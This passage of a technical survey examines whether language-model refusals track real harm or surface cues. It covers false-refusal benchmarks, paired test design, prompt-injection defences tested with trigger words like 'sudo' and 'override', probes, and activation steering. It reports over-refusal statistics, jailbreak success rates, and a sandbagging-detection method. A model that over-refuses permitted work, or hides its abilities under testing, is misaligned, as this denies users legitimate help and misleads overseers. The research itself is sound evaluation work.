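| Mostly tracks harm | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80–90% |

The keyword rule and the random model refuse at the same rate, but the keyword rule always treats both requests in a pair the same way. A tester can tell the keyword rule from blanket caution with pairs that contain no alarming words, because the keyword rule answers both requests and the cautious model refuses both.

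Averages can make such models look better than they are. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) scores XSTest by averaging the error rates on safe and unsafe prompts, weighted 250/450 and 200/450. A model that refuses everything has an error rate of 56%, and a model that answers everything has an error rate of 44%. Both therefore seem to get about half the test right, though neither distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. On FalseReject, a 2025 successor to these benchmarks, the same paper measures only the share of harmless prompts that get a safe and at least partly useful answer.

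If a study reports only separate rates for its pairs, readers can still work out limits for the pair score. Let H be the share of harmful members refused and A the share of harmless members answered. Then

max(0, H + A − 1) ≤ pair score ≤ min(H, A)

The last row of the table gives a range because the model fails on 10% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones, and these failures may fall in the same pairs or in different ones.

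### Cues that remain in a pair

A harmful request and its harmless counterpart must differ somewhere, and the model can use that difference as a cue. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the frame of a harmful instruction, such as "Write a tutorial on how to", and replaces the action and its object with harmless ones. This is a good test of whether the model refuses based on phrasing, but a weak test of whether it refuses based on keywords, because the replacement removes the alarming words along with the harm.

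The prompts in Reblitz-Richardson's pairs have more of their subject in common. In one pair, the first prompt asks for help embezzling an employer's funds "without getting caught", and the second asks for help handling those funds "honestly". A model could still refuse the first and answer the second based on those phrases alone, without knowing what embezzlement is.

Testers can reduce this problem by using each telling word in both harmful and harmless requests. For example, one pair might contrast a bank's genuine warning about PIN theft with a fake warning that gets customers to reveal their PIN. If each telling word is about equally common in harmful and harmless requests across the whole set, no single word can predict the label. Testers can check how well the balancing worked by running the surface baseline on the pairs. XSTest's small edits did not remove every clue, since Tsatsos's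 character-based classifier did better than chance on it.

A tester can also write more than two versions of a request. Reblitz-Richardson wrote requests at five levels of severity, from setting a monthly budget to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale, and kept the wording as similar as possible. The intermediate levels show where the model starts to refuse, and the tester can compare that point with the threshold in the developer's policy.

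Some benchmarks of harmful requests come with harmless counterparts. *Membrane* (2026) used the ones supplied with AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. HarmBench has none, so *Membrane* used counterparts written by a language model and checked by people. The check matters because if a counterpart is still slightly harmful, a correct refusal will look like a false one.

### Harmless tests of a defence against prompt injection

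Li and colleagues used harmless requests to look for shortcuts in models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. They applied two training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, to a Llama 3 model and a Mistral model, and designed tests for position, trigger words and unfamiliar topics.

The position test joins two unrelated exam questions into one prompt, x = [x_A; x_B], and compares the refusal rates RR(x_A) and RR(x_B). The two rates should be about equal if position makes no difference. The table gives the results for MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark.

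| Model | First question refused | Second question refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, no defence | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

If the undefended models saw each question on its own, as the paper's description suggests, the rise from 4% to 90% for Llama with StruQ exaggerates the effect of training. The gap between 6% and 90% within the defended model does not have this problem. In a further experiment with five questions per prompt, the undefended Mistral model kept answering at every position, while the StruQ version's response rate dropped sharply from the second question on.

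Li and colleagues counted a refusal whenever they could not extract an answer, so the refusal figures also include questions that a model skipped or answered in the wrong format.

These defences are partly meant to make models distrust later text. In a typical injection attack, the developer's instruction comes first and a malicious instruction comes later, inside a web page or document. The Llama prompts put the second question in a separate "input" field, and StruQ trains a model to give such fields less authority, so some of the 90% may be intended behaviour. However, the system prompt had explicitly asked for answers to both questions, so answering the second would not have meant obeying an attacker. The Mistral prompts put both questions in the same user message, and the defended models still failed to answer 62% and 90% of the second questions.

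A fairer test would vary the order of the questions separately from the field they appear in. The model's behaviour should change with the field if it responds to authority, and with the order if it follows a position rule.

The trigger test starts with a harmless prompt x. One copy, x⁺ᵗ, has an added word that is common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override". Another, x⁺ʳ, has a random technical word of similar length and the same part of speech. If the model relies on the attack word,

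P(reject | x⁺ᵗ) ≫ P(reject | x) ≈ P(reject | x⁺ʳ)

The control word matters because adding any word can make a prompt strange. Li and colleagues state that control words did not have the same effect, but they give no figures. Their main results compare 113 prompts, each containing three trigger words, with a different set of ordinary prompts. They asked the language models to say whether each prompt was an injection, rather than to carry it out. The undefended Llama model flagged 2% of the ordinary prompts and 7% of those with triggers. The figures were 1% and 12% with StruQ, and 0% and 16% with SecAlign. Mistral with SecAlign flagged almost no prompts in either set.

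The largest increases, of 40 and 49 percentage points, came from two separate guard products, ProtectAI and Lakera Guard. Li and colleagues then made a better comparison by removing the trigger words from the same 113 prompts. ProtectAI's rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, but Lakera Guard's fell only from 58.5% to 47.7%. The trigger words therefore account for about three-quarters of ProtectAI's increase but only about a fifth of Lakera Guard's.

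For unfamiliar topics, Li and colleagues measured accuracy instead of refusal. They predicted that defended models would do worse on topics missing from their training, T_test, than on familiar ones, T_train:

Acc(T_test) < Acc(T_train)

Llama's average accuracy on three exam benchmarks fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and 22.4% with SecAlign. Mistral's fell from 23.3% to 12.1% and 10.1%. But the experiment didn't include familiar topics for comparison, so a general loss of ability would explain the results equally well. Three of the four averages for defended models also match the two-question test's averages within rounding, which suggests that unanswered second questions caused much of the fall. The evidence for a topic shortcut is therefore weak. A developer could get better evidence by comparing refusals of harmless questions on topics that did and did not appear in the fine-tuning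 data.

### Refusing part of a topic

A developer may want a model to refuse only some requests about a subject. For example, a civics tutor should explain how an election works but decline to write propaganda about it. López-Ávila and colleagues call the whole topic Ω and the part that the model should refuse H. The ideal rule is

T(x) = 1 if x is in H, and 0 if x is anywhere else in Ω

A general guard model may not be able to apply such a rule. For instance, LlamaGuard-3's elections category covers false information about how voting works but not political manipulation.

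López-Ávila and colleagues turned each harmful training prompt into a harmful paraphrase and a harmless request on the same subject. They made 1,539 test pairs in the same way from a separate set of prompts. One model trained without the harmless requests refused 91.88% of the harmful test prompts and 32.94% of the harmless ones. After they added about 5,000 harmless requests to its training data, it refused 87.72% and 4.16%. It therefore answered about 443 more harmless prompts, but also failed to refuse about 64 more harmful ones.

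Based on the limits given earlier, the pair score rose from between 59% and 67% before the change to between 84% and 88% afterwards. The model had therefore become better at telling the two members of a pair apart, not just more willing to answer.

The same automated process generated the training pairs and the test pairs, so the model may have partly learned how that process phrases harmless requests. The researchers had also not finished checking the two sets for near-duplicates. Pairs written by people who have not seen the training data would be a stronger test.

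### Training against false refusal

Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data is the most direct way to reduce false refusals. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied why false refusals arise by fine-tuning three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals of harmful prompts. Refusals of harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes rose together during training. The two larger models ended up refusing more than 90% of the harmful prompts, and refusals of the lookalikes passed 20%.

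Their explanation is that training on one prompt changes the model's response to another in proportion to how similar the two are in their effect on the model's weights. If x is a harmful training prompt and x′ is some other prompt,

ΔP(refuse | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here K measures how much the two prompts' gradients overlap. A prompt's gradient is the direction in which the weights would have to move to change the model's output on that prompt. The overlap between harmful prompts and their lookalikes was high from the start and stayed high. On this account, teaching a model to refuse "How can I kill a person?" also pushes it towards refusing "How can I kill a Python process?"

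Lu and colleagues added a contrastive stage before the refusal training. It adjusts the model so that harmful prompts and the harmless ones that resemble them produce less similar activations at a middle layer, while prompts within each group produce more similar ones. The later layers stay fixed during this stage. The researchers report that this reduced false refusals while keeping the benefits of safety training.

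The contrastive stage used XSTest's 250 safe prompts as its harmless lookalikes, so XSTest is no longer an independent test of the resulting models. The harmful prompts came from a different data set, so the model could have learned to tell the two sets apart by style. Matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts would have made this shortcut much harder to learn.

The form of the refusals in the training data also matters. When Kim and Kim moved the stock refusal sentence from the beginning of each training reply to the end, their Llama model answered 60% of XSTest's safe prompts instead of 39%, and still complied with only 2% of AdvBench's harmful requests. In *Think Before Refusal*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a short reflection on a harmful request before refusing it. Llama 2 70B answered 96% of XSTest's safe prompts when trained with reflections written by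 GPT-4, and 64% when trained without reflections. Neither version gave a harmful reply to any of XSTest's unsafe prompts. The safety examples contained no harmless lookalikes, so the model had not simply memorised which alarming words were acceptable.

### When the text does not settle the harm

Cui and colleagues quote an example from OpenAI in which the owner of a small shop asks about popular shoplifting methods to look out for. OpenAI expects a model to answer, but a thief could send the same message. No test can show whether a model recognises harm in a request if the text does not determine whether the request is harmful.

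Even experts disagree about borderline requests. In the OR-Bench study, human experts' labels matched the reference labels 94% of the time. Several people should therefore label each test item according to the developer's policy. The pair score should include only the items they agree on, and testers can report the model's behaviour on the rest separately.

Pairs that differ only in the user's stated purpose need particular care. A model might refuse to list shoplifting methods for an anonymous user and list them for someone who claims to own a shop. It has then responded to a claim that anyone can make up. The claim is useful evidence only if honest users make it more often than thieves do:

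odds of a thief after the claim = odds before × P(claim | thief) / P(claim | honest user)

Suppose there is one thief for every nine honest users. If half of the honest users say they own a shop and only 5% of thieves do, there is one thief for every 90 honest users among those who make the claim. But if thieves learn that the claim works and half of them use it, the ratio returns to one in every nine honest users. People who test safeguards already know ways around them. In spring 2026, US government investigators used common techniques to get feasible attack information from four leading chatbots, according to the Government Accountability Office's report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

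A stated purpose can also trigger refusals. The post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a test of four models on 100 items from a harmless task. Adding that phrase made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models, refuse more often, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task. Because the task was harmless, the phrase gave a model that tracked harm no reason to be more cautious.

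The two requests in a better pair call for different information. For example, one asks which signs of shoplifting staff should watch for, and the other asks how to steal without staff noticing. The model should answer the first whoever sends it, and claiming to own a shop does not make the second harmless. Testers can still use pairs that differ only in stated purpose to measure how much weight a model gives to unverified claims, but they should leave those results out of the pair score.

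## What do the model's explanations and internal states add?

A refusal model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or may have recognised it and answered anyway. The two failures need different remedies. A model that cannot tell a fake bank message from a genuine one needs to learn more about fraud, while one that can, but refuses only when it sees the word "scam", needs training that connects its refusals to that distinction. Developers can try to tell which failure occurred by asking the model about the request and examining its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

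### Asking the model about the request

The developer sends each test request as a user would and records whether the model refuses. In a second conversation, the developer asks the model whether the request is harmful, yes or no, and in a third, what harm an answer could do. The conversations are separate because a model that has just refused is likely to give answers that justify the refusal.

| Request | Refuses? | Calls it harmful? | Likely reason |
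|---|---|---|---|
| Write a fake bank message (no alarming words) | No | Yes | Refusal does not use what the model knows about the harm |
| Write a fake bank message (no alarming words) | No | No | The model does not recognise the harm |
| How do I report a scam text? | Yes | No | Refusal depends on a cue or on general caution |
| How do I report a scam text? | Yes | Yes | The label may depend on the same cue as the refusal |

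Tests of a model's harm labels need the same safeguards as tests of its refusals, including harmless requests and matched pairs, because the model may call everything harmful or label requests by their keywords. Its explanations should name the harm in the particular request. "Fraud is illegal" fits any request about fraud, while "the message pretends to come from a bank to get someone's PIN" fits only a few.

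### Four capabilities measured separately

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, from April 2026, tests whether a model uses the same weights to write harmful replies, refuse requests, label them and explain the harm. The researchers looked for weights that support one of these capabilities, set them to zero, and measured all four again. To find the weights behind harmful replies, they used the loss L, which is lower when the model gives a harmful reply a higher probability. Setting a weight W to zero changes the loss by approximately

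ΔL ≈ −W · ∂L/∂W

They removed weights for which this change was large and positive, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. The removed weights made up at most about 0.001% of the model's weights. The table shows the results for two models.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen2.5-14B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of replies (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
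| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmless | 98% | 68% | 100% | 88% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The researchers supplied the opening of the reply for every measure except refusal, because the altered models otherwise refused many requests for a label and nearly all requests for an explanation. The models lost most of their ability to write harmful replies but could still recognise and explain harm. Their recognition was less accurate than before, though, and the altered Llama called 32% of harmless requests harmful, up from 2%.

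The original Llama also shows why the questions need separate answers. It called 99% of harmful requests harmful but refused only 85% of them.

After the researchers removed the weights behind labelling, the Qwen model called none of the harmful requests harmful but still refused 81% of them. Its refusals evidently did not depend on how it would answer a yes-or-no question. The change may have removed little more than the tendency to answer "yes", since the model's explanations still scored 4.5 out of 5. In Llama, the researchers could not remove labelling without also damaging the model's general knowledge and fluency.

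The study also tested whether different kinds of harmful reply depend on the same weights. Removing weights identified from malware requests greatly reduced harmful replies about hate speech, physical harm and adult content. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Some of the reduction came from refusing more often in general, as Llama's refusal rate on harmless personal finance questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. But increased refusal cannot explain all of it, because harmful replies also became much rarer when the researchers had disabled refusal.

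The model uses this shared mechanism to write harmful text, not to recognise harmful requests. A model could use the same weights to write a romance scam and a fake invoice, yet refuse only the request whose vocabulary appeared in its fine-tuning data. The finding is therefore weak evidence that refusal will extend to a held-out typology.

### Why a good explanation may not be the cause of a refusal

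A language model learns much about why fraud is wrong from its pretraining text, before it is trained to refuse. A model that refuses any request containing the word "scam" can therefore explain the harm scams do very well, even though none of that knowledge affected its decision. Fine-tuning can make such explanations more common without changing the decision. A model trained on replies that put a stock refusal before the explanation, as many of Kim and Kim's did, can produce the explanation after it has already decided.

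Fluent explanations can also be wrong. When the April 2026 study removed a larger set of weights that support refusal from Qwen, the model still wrote readable explanations of why requests were harmful, but their average quality fell from 5.0 to 2.4. It said the problem with a request for help pirating software was that "pirate software" is an ambiguous phrase. A judge that scored only style and confidence could have missed this.

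Reasoning that a model writes before it replies is more likely to affect the decision, because the model generates its answer partly from that text. Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments with fixed reasoning support this. But reasoning can affect a refusal and still be based on a cue, for example if the model writes that any request mentioning a scam must be harmful.

A better test uses the model's explanation to predict how it will respond to edited versions of a request. Suppose a model says it refused a request because the message would impersonate a bank. The tester writes one version that removes the impersonation but keeps the alarming words, and another that keeps the impersonation but removes those words. If the explanation is right, the model should answer the first and refuse the second. Over a few hundred requests, the share of correct predictions measures how well the model's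 stated reasons match its behaviour. A perfect score would show that those reasons describe what its refusals depend on, but would not prove that the model used them internally.

### Probes and directions

Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). A probe learns to predict something about a prompt, such as whether it is harmful, from the activations alone, while the model's weights stay fixed.

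Researchers often summarise the difference between two groups of prompts as a direction, which is the difference between their mean activations. If a(x) is the activation for prompt x at a particular layer and token, the direction from harmless to harmful prompts is

d = (1/n₁) Σ a(x) over harmful prompts − (1/n₀) Σ a(x) over harmless prompts

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of prompts. A prompt scores high on this direction if the dot product a(x) · d is large. Researchers can also add a multiple of d to the activations while the model runs and see how its output changes, which is known as steering.

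A direction calculated from harmful and harmless prompts will also include any cue that differs between them. Let h(x) be 1 for a harmful request and c(x) be 1 for a request with some cue, as before. Suppose that harm changes the activation by u and the cue changes it by v:

a(x) = a₀ + h(x) · u + c(x) · v + noise

If the noise averages out, the difference of means is

d = u + [P(c = 1 | h = 1) − P(c = 1 | h = 0)] · v

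For example, if the cue appears in 90% of the harmful prompts and 10% of the harmless ones, d = u + 0.8v. Suppose u has length 1, v has length 3, and they are at right angles. Harm then adds u · d = 1 to a prompt's score, while the cue adds v · d = 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. A harmless request with the cue would score much higher than a harmful request without it, even though the activations contain good information about harm. If the cue is equally common in both groups, the second term disappears and d = u. Matched pairs with balanced wording are therefore as useful for studying activations as for testing refusals.

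### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so a direction in a model's activations that separates the two kinds of request could represent either harm or the decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished these by examining harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for accepted harmful instructions resembled those for other harmful instructions. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that the chat format adds, they resembled those for other accepted instructions. The activations therefore seemed to depend on harm at the end of the instruction and on the model's decision a few tokens later. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness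 and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

Steering a model along either the harm direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone do not show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether a user's request could cause harm. When the request was to make a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

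A reader of the authors' online summary objected that a true refusal would decline to answer the question rather than answer "No". The authors replied that the refusal direction may work more shallowly, by making refusal words such as "No" more likely. If so, an unchanged "No" is weak evidence that the model's judgment of the harm stayed the same. The result for the harm direction is more convincing, because the direction that makes a model decline ordinary requests made it say "Certainly" here.

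The separation also varies across layers. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the two directions in Llama-3.1-8B were most similar around layer 12 and much less similar in layers 20 to 28. Reblitz-Richardson reports a similarity of 0.16 in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS.

If harm and refusal are separate signals, a developer cannot infer one from the other. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm signal survived fine-tuning that taught a model to accept harmful instructions. A model with a clear harm signal may therefore refuse based on harm, refuse based on a keyword, or not refuse at all.

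Chua and colleagues tried to connect the signals by fine-tuning. Let p_harm and p_ref be the cosine similarities between a prompt's activations and the two directions. For a harmful prompt, the training penalty was

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

which is zero only when both similarities reach a chosen margin m. For a harmless prompt, the penalty was zero only when neither similarity was positive. The method applied similar penalties while the model wrote its reply, and it also trained the model on written refusals. The average success rate of jailbreaks fell by a factor of 4.67 in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.75 in Qwen2.5-7B, and false refusals became less common than before.

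The fall in false refusals makes it unlikely that the models had just become more cautious. However, the original directions came from 300 AdvBench requests and 300 harmless prompts from a separate collection of chats. The directions could therefore reflect AdvBench's overt wording, in which case the training would connect refusal partly to that wording.

*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* examines what is left of a category's harm direction after removing the part it shares with harm in general. If v_c is the direction for one category and g is the general harm direction scaled to length 1, the remainder is

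r_c = v_c − (v_c · g) g

The researchers calculated this remainder for 11 categories in three models, using pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that were similar in topic and form. They then added each remainder to the activations of harmless requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, the remainder for hate and harassment raised the share of requests that the model judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points, but caused it to refuse only 1.0% of them. The remainder for illegal activity raised harm judgments by 5.1 points and caused the model to refuse 7.1%.

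The categories with the largest effects on harm judgments were much the same in all three models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97. The correlations for refusals were lower, at 0.59 to 0.80. This could be because models learn similar ideas of harm from pretraining but connect them to refusal differently in later training. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so their harm directions could partly reflect the decision to refuse. They took the activations from the end of the instruction to reduce this problem.

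### Probes that learned shortcuts

Wang and colleagues tested whether probes detect harm or just differences between data sets. They trained probes on the final-layer activations of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the data sets used in training. A probe could reach this accuracy without detecting harm, as the researchers' word-count results had suggested, so they also tested the probes on other prompts.

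| Test prompts | Correct label | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | Harmless | 79–95% |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0–31% |
| AdvBench | Harmful | 0–43% |
| Harmful prompts with the harmful content replaced | Harmless | 8–37% |
| The same replaced prompts, paraphrased | Harmless | 83–100% |
| XSTest safe prompts | Harmless | 20–60% |

The probes in the first three rows were trained on one set of harmful prompts and one set of ordinary instructions, then tested on different data. They mostly classified the new harmless prompts correctly but missed most of the harmful ones. A badly placed threshold could explain some of these misses. A probe might score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones in a new data set, yet score both below the threshold it learned in training. AUC would have shown whether this happened, because it does not depend on a threshold.

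Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content in prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar the same, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts and on ordinary instructions still classified 63% to 92% of the new prompts as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the new prompts, the probes classified almost all of them as harmless in most tests, so they had clearly relied on phrasing. But the study didn't test paraphrased harmful prompts, so we don't know whether the probes could detect any harm in the new phrasing or would have classified everything as harmless.

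### From the probe back to the model

A probe's reliance on shortcuts does not show that the refusal model relies on them too. The two learned from different examples, and the probe could have used any feature in the activations that fitted its own training data. As the calculation with u and v showed, a probe can follow a cue even when the activations also contain a usable harm signal.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence that we can learn little from probes' failures about what a model learned in refusal training. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done little to combine the words into a meaning, were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data. The data sets were evidently so easy to separate that a probe needed nothing deeper. Probes also did about equally badly on AdvBench whether they used base models (33% to 47% accuracy) or the corresponding instruction-tuned models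 (34% to 43%).

The most direct evidence comes from having the models label prompts as harmful or harmless. Three of them correctly labelled 96.5% to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as harmful, and at least 99.8% of ordinary instructions as harmless. The models could therefore use information that the probes had missed. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the models understand harmfulness when asked goes too far, because AdvBench and HarmBench are full of overtly harmful wording. A fairer test would have used the replaced prompts and XSTest, where the wording is misleading.

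If a probe correctly separates matched pairs it wasn't trained on, the model's activations must contain information that distinguishes the two members of each pair. But that information may not affect whether the model refuses.

### Three training methods in three models

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared the internal effects of three ways to teach refusal to base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. One copy of each model learned by imitation, a second by imitation with written reasoning about whether the request was harmful, and a third by a preference method called ORPO. The two imitation methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of replies, so it used a set of 11,179 prompts instead. Differences between ORPO and the other methods may therefore partly reflect the data.

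To find which parts of a model affect refusal, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful prompt, replaced one part's activation with the activation from a harmless prompt, and measured how much the output changed:

effect = (S_patched − S_harmful) / (S_harmless − S_harmful)

Here S measures how strongly the model favors a refusal word over a compliance word at the start of its reply. If S is 4 for the harmful prompt, −4 for the harmless one and 0 after the replacement, the effect is (0 − 4) / (−4 − 4) = 0.5. A positive effect means the part promoted refusal, and a negative one means it suppressed refusal. The parts were attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward blocks, which process each token's information separately.

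| Model | Training | Unsafe replies to harmful prompts | Safe XSTest prompts refused | Parts with the largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Imitation | 34.3% | 59.6% | One attention head |
| Llama | With reasoning | 6.7% | 42.8% | One feed-forward block |
| Llama | ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | Several feed-forward blocks |
| Gemma | Imitation | 31.0% | 36.0% | Spread evenly |
| Gemma | With reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% | A few feed-forward blocks |
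| Gemma | ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% | Spread evenly |
| Qwen | Imitation | 7.4% | 62.4% | Feed-forward blocks |
| Qwen | With reasoning | 4.3% | 24.0% | Feed-forward blocks |
| Qwen | ORPO | 3.8% | 32.0% | Feed-forward blocks |

How the models computed refusal depended on both the training method and the choice of model. In Qwen, feed-forward blocks dominated this computation under all three methods. In every model, the refusal directions from imitation and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning.

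The models also had different weaknesses. After imitation training, Llama gave unsafe replies to 65% of harmful requests presented as role play, and Gemma to roughly 50% to 60% of those using role play and similar disguises. Qwen handled such requests better but was weaker on simple encodings. Even after ORPO, it gave unsafe replies to 18.3% of harmful requests with the vowels removed. Each class had only 60 requests, so the 95% interval for that figure runs from about 11% to 30%, and the paper describes these results as preliminary.

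Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the internal differences explain the weaknesses. They argue that attention heads are sensitive to particular words, so a model whose refusals depend on these heads is easier to mislead with a new framing. Their own results for Gemma do not fit this well. The imitation and ORPO versions both spread refusal evenly across their parts, but the imitation version often failed on reframed requests and the ORPO version never did. Qwen's weakness on encoded requests also predates the fine-tuning, since the base model gave unsafe replies to more than 70% of them.

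For a developer checking whether a model learned a shortcut, the behavioural columns are more informative than the internal one. Gemma trained with reasoning refused only 0.8% of safe XSTest prompts and gave few unsafe replies, which suggests it distinguished harm from alarming words better than the other versions of Gemma. Its refusals depend on feed-forward blocks, but this does not show whether those blocks respond to harm or to a cue.

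### What internal evidence needs before it counts

A finding about a model's internal states needs a control that could expose a false positive. Reblitz-Richardson first found that adding the harm direction reversed 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's harm judgments. In a repeat that matched the strength of the change and included a random direction for comparison, the harm direction reversed none. The evidence that this direction affects judgments now comes from Qwen2.5-14B, where it reversed 33%.

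Controls also weakened a result about encoded requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a probe to detect content in encoded text, and a standard statistical test suggested that it worked for 14 encodings. When they compared the probe's results with those on text that could not be decoded, only two of the 14 remained. They withdrew their claim about the model's internals, partly because the probe had shown only a correlation.

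The data need to separate harm from everything that usually accompanies it. An early analysis in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) made harm and refusal look like separate features, but false refusals triggered by keywords had exaggerated the difference. Developers should calculate directions from harmful and harmless requests with cues balanced across the two groups, then test those directions on request types and sources that weren't used to calculate them.

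Finally, developers need to change the signal inside the model and see whether refusals change. They can do this with harmless requests that the model normally answers, which avoids producing harmful text. They add the harm direction to one copy of the activations, a cue direction to another and a random direction to a third, all at the same strength. If the cue direction causes many more refusals than the random one, the cue can influence the decision. The changes should be no larger than the differences in activations between real prompts, because larger changes may have effects that never occur in normal use.

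Developers also have to check that the altered model still works. When Nguyen and colleagues steered their Llama models towards refusal, the imitation version's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to zero. In another steering experiment, the model produced only the word "I" repeatedly, which a program that searches for refusal phrases could count as a refusal. Even without steering, one Gemma model refused 18 of 256 harmless prompts in one run and answered them in a second, so a small change in the refusal rate after an intervention may be just ordinary variation.

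## Do the tests detect shortcuts whose cause is known?

When a model fails one of the tests described so far, nobody can look up the rule it learned to see whether the test was right. Developers can instead try the test on models whose rule they know. They change the training data so that one copy of a model learns a particular shortcut and another does not, then check whether the test distinguishes the two. Doctors evaluate blood tests similarly, on people they already know to be ill or healthy.

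Two numbers describe how well the test did:

detection rate = (models with the shortcut that the test flags) / (all models with the shortcut)

false-alarm rate = (models without the shortcut that the test flags) / (all models without it)

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate each mean little without the other, since a test that flags every model has a detection rate of 100%. Suppose a test flags 8 of 10 models with a planted shortcut and 2 of 10 without one. A flag is four times as common among models with the shortcut, so it is useful evidence of one. With only 10 models in each group, though, the 95% confidence intervals run from 49% to 94% for the detection rate and from 6% to 51% for the false-alarm rate.

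A stricter threshold lowers both the share of shortcuts caught and the share of genuine models wrongly flagged, so testers should fix the threshold in advance. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a method for catching sandbagging, in which a model hides its real behaviour during a test. At a threshold that flagged 10% of 171 genuine models, the method caught 28 of 31 runs with "targeted" manipulation but only 11 of 31 with "uniform" manipulation. Testers should therefore report a separate detection rate for each kind of shortcut.

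### Removing the harm from training requests

The training requests themselves can supply cues of known origin. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which rarely refused anything, on harmful requests paired with refusals. GPT-4o rewrote each harmful request to remove the harm and keep everything else, and the paper used a rewrite only if GPT-4o would answer it. If the rewriting worked and the fine-tuned model still refuses one of these requests, something other than harm must have caused the refusal. The paper also created three more versions of each rewrite, each less like the original than the last.

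| Harmless request | Refused before training | Refused after training on harmful requests only | Refused after training with ordinary harmless examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of a training request | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Same content, reworded | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| One detail dropped | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Several details dropped | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

Rewording alone barely changed the refusal rate, while dropping details lowered it by up to 26 percentage points. This suggests the model reacted more to what the training requests were about than to their exact words, although the reworded versions still shared some vocabulary with the originals. Llama 2, trained by a slightly different method, showed a similar pattern. It refused 67% of the remainders with ordinary examples added, up from 22% without them, and 32% of the most distant versions.

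Part of the 71% probably reflects a general tendency to refuse requests. In a separate comparison, the same Llama 3 model, also fine-tuned with ordinary harmless examples, refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, which are unrelated to breaking into filing cabinets. The paper does not state whether the two comparisons gave the harmless examples equal weight in training, so the models may have differed. Still, anyone who repeats the experiment should include some unrelated harmless requests, and count only refusals above the rate for those requests as evidence of a specific cue.

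That separate comparison tested a remedy. Two copies of the model trained on the harmful requests. One also trained on about 22,000 generic instructions with ordinary answers from the Alpaca collection, and the other on 248 harmless examples made from the remainders.

| Measure | Before training | 22,000 generic examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused (Koala) | 5.00% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
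| Maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0.00% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Hard harmless lookalikes refused (OR-Bench) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 84.55% | 0.00% | 2.12% |

The matched examples led to far fewer false refusals with about one-ninetieth of the data, but the model also answered more harmful requests. This increase was larger with reinforcement learning, where compliance on SORRY-Bench was 8.22% with generic examples and 25.33% with matched ones. The paper describes its method as bringing refusals below their starting level, but this model's refusals ended above that level on every harmless benchmark.

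To test whether the matched examples helped because they resembled the harmful requests or because they were better examples in general, the researchers made the harmless training examples from the more distant versions of the remainders. Refusals of ordinary chat requests rose from 21% to 55% and 60%, about as high as with the generic data, so the resemblance seems to account for most of the benefit. This is better evidence of a learned cue than the first experiment, because the researchers changed the link between the cue and refusal and saw false refusals change with it.

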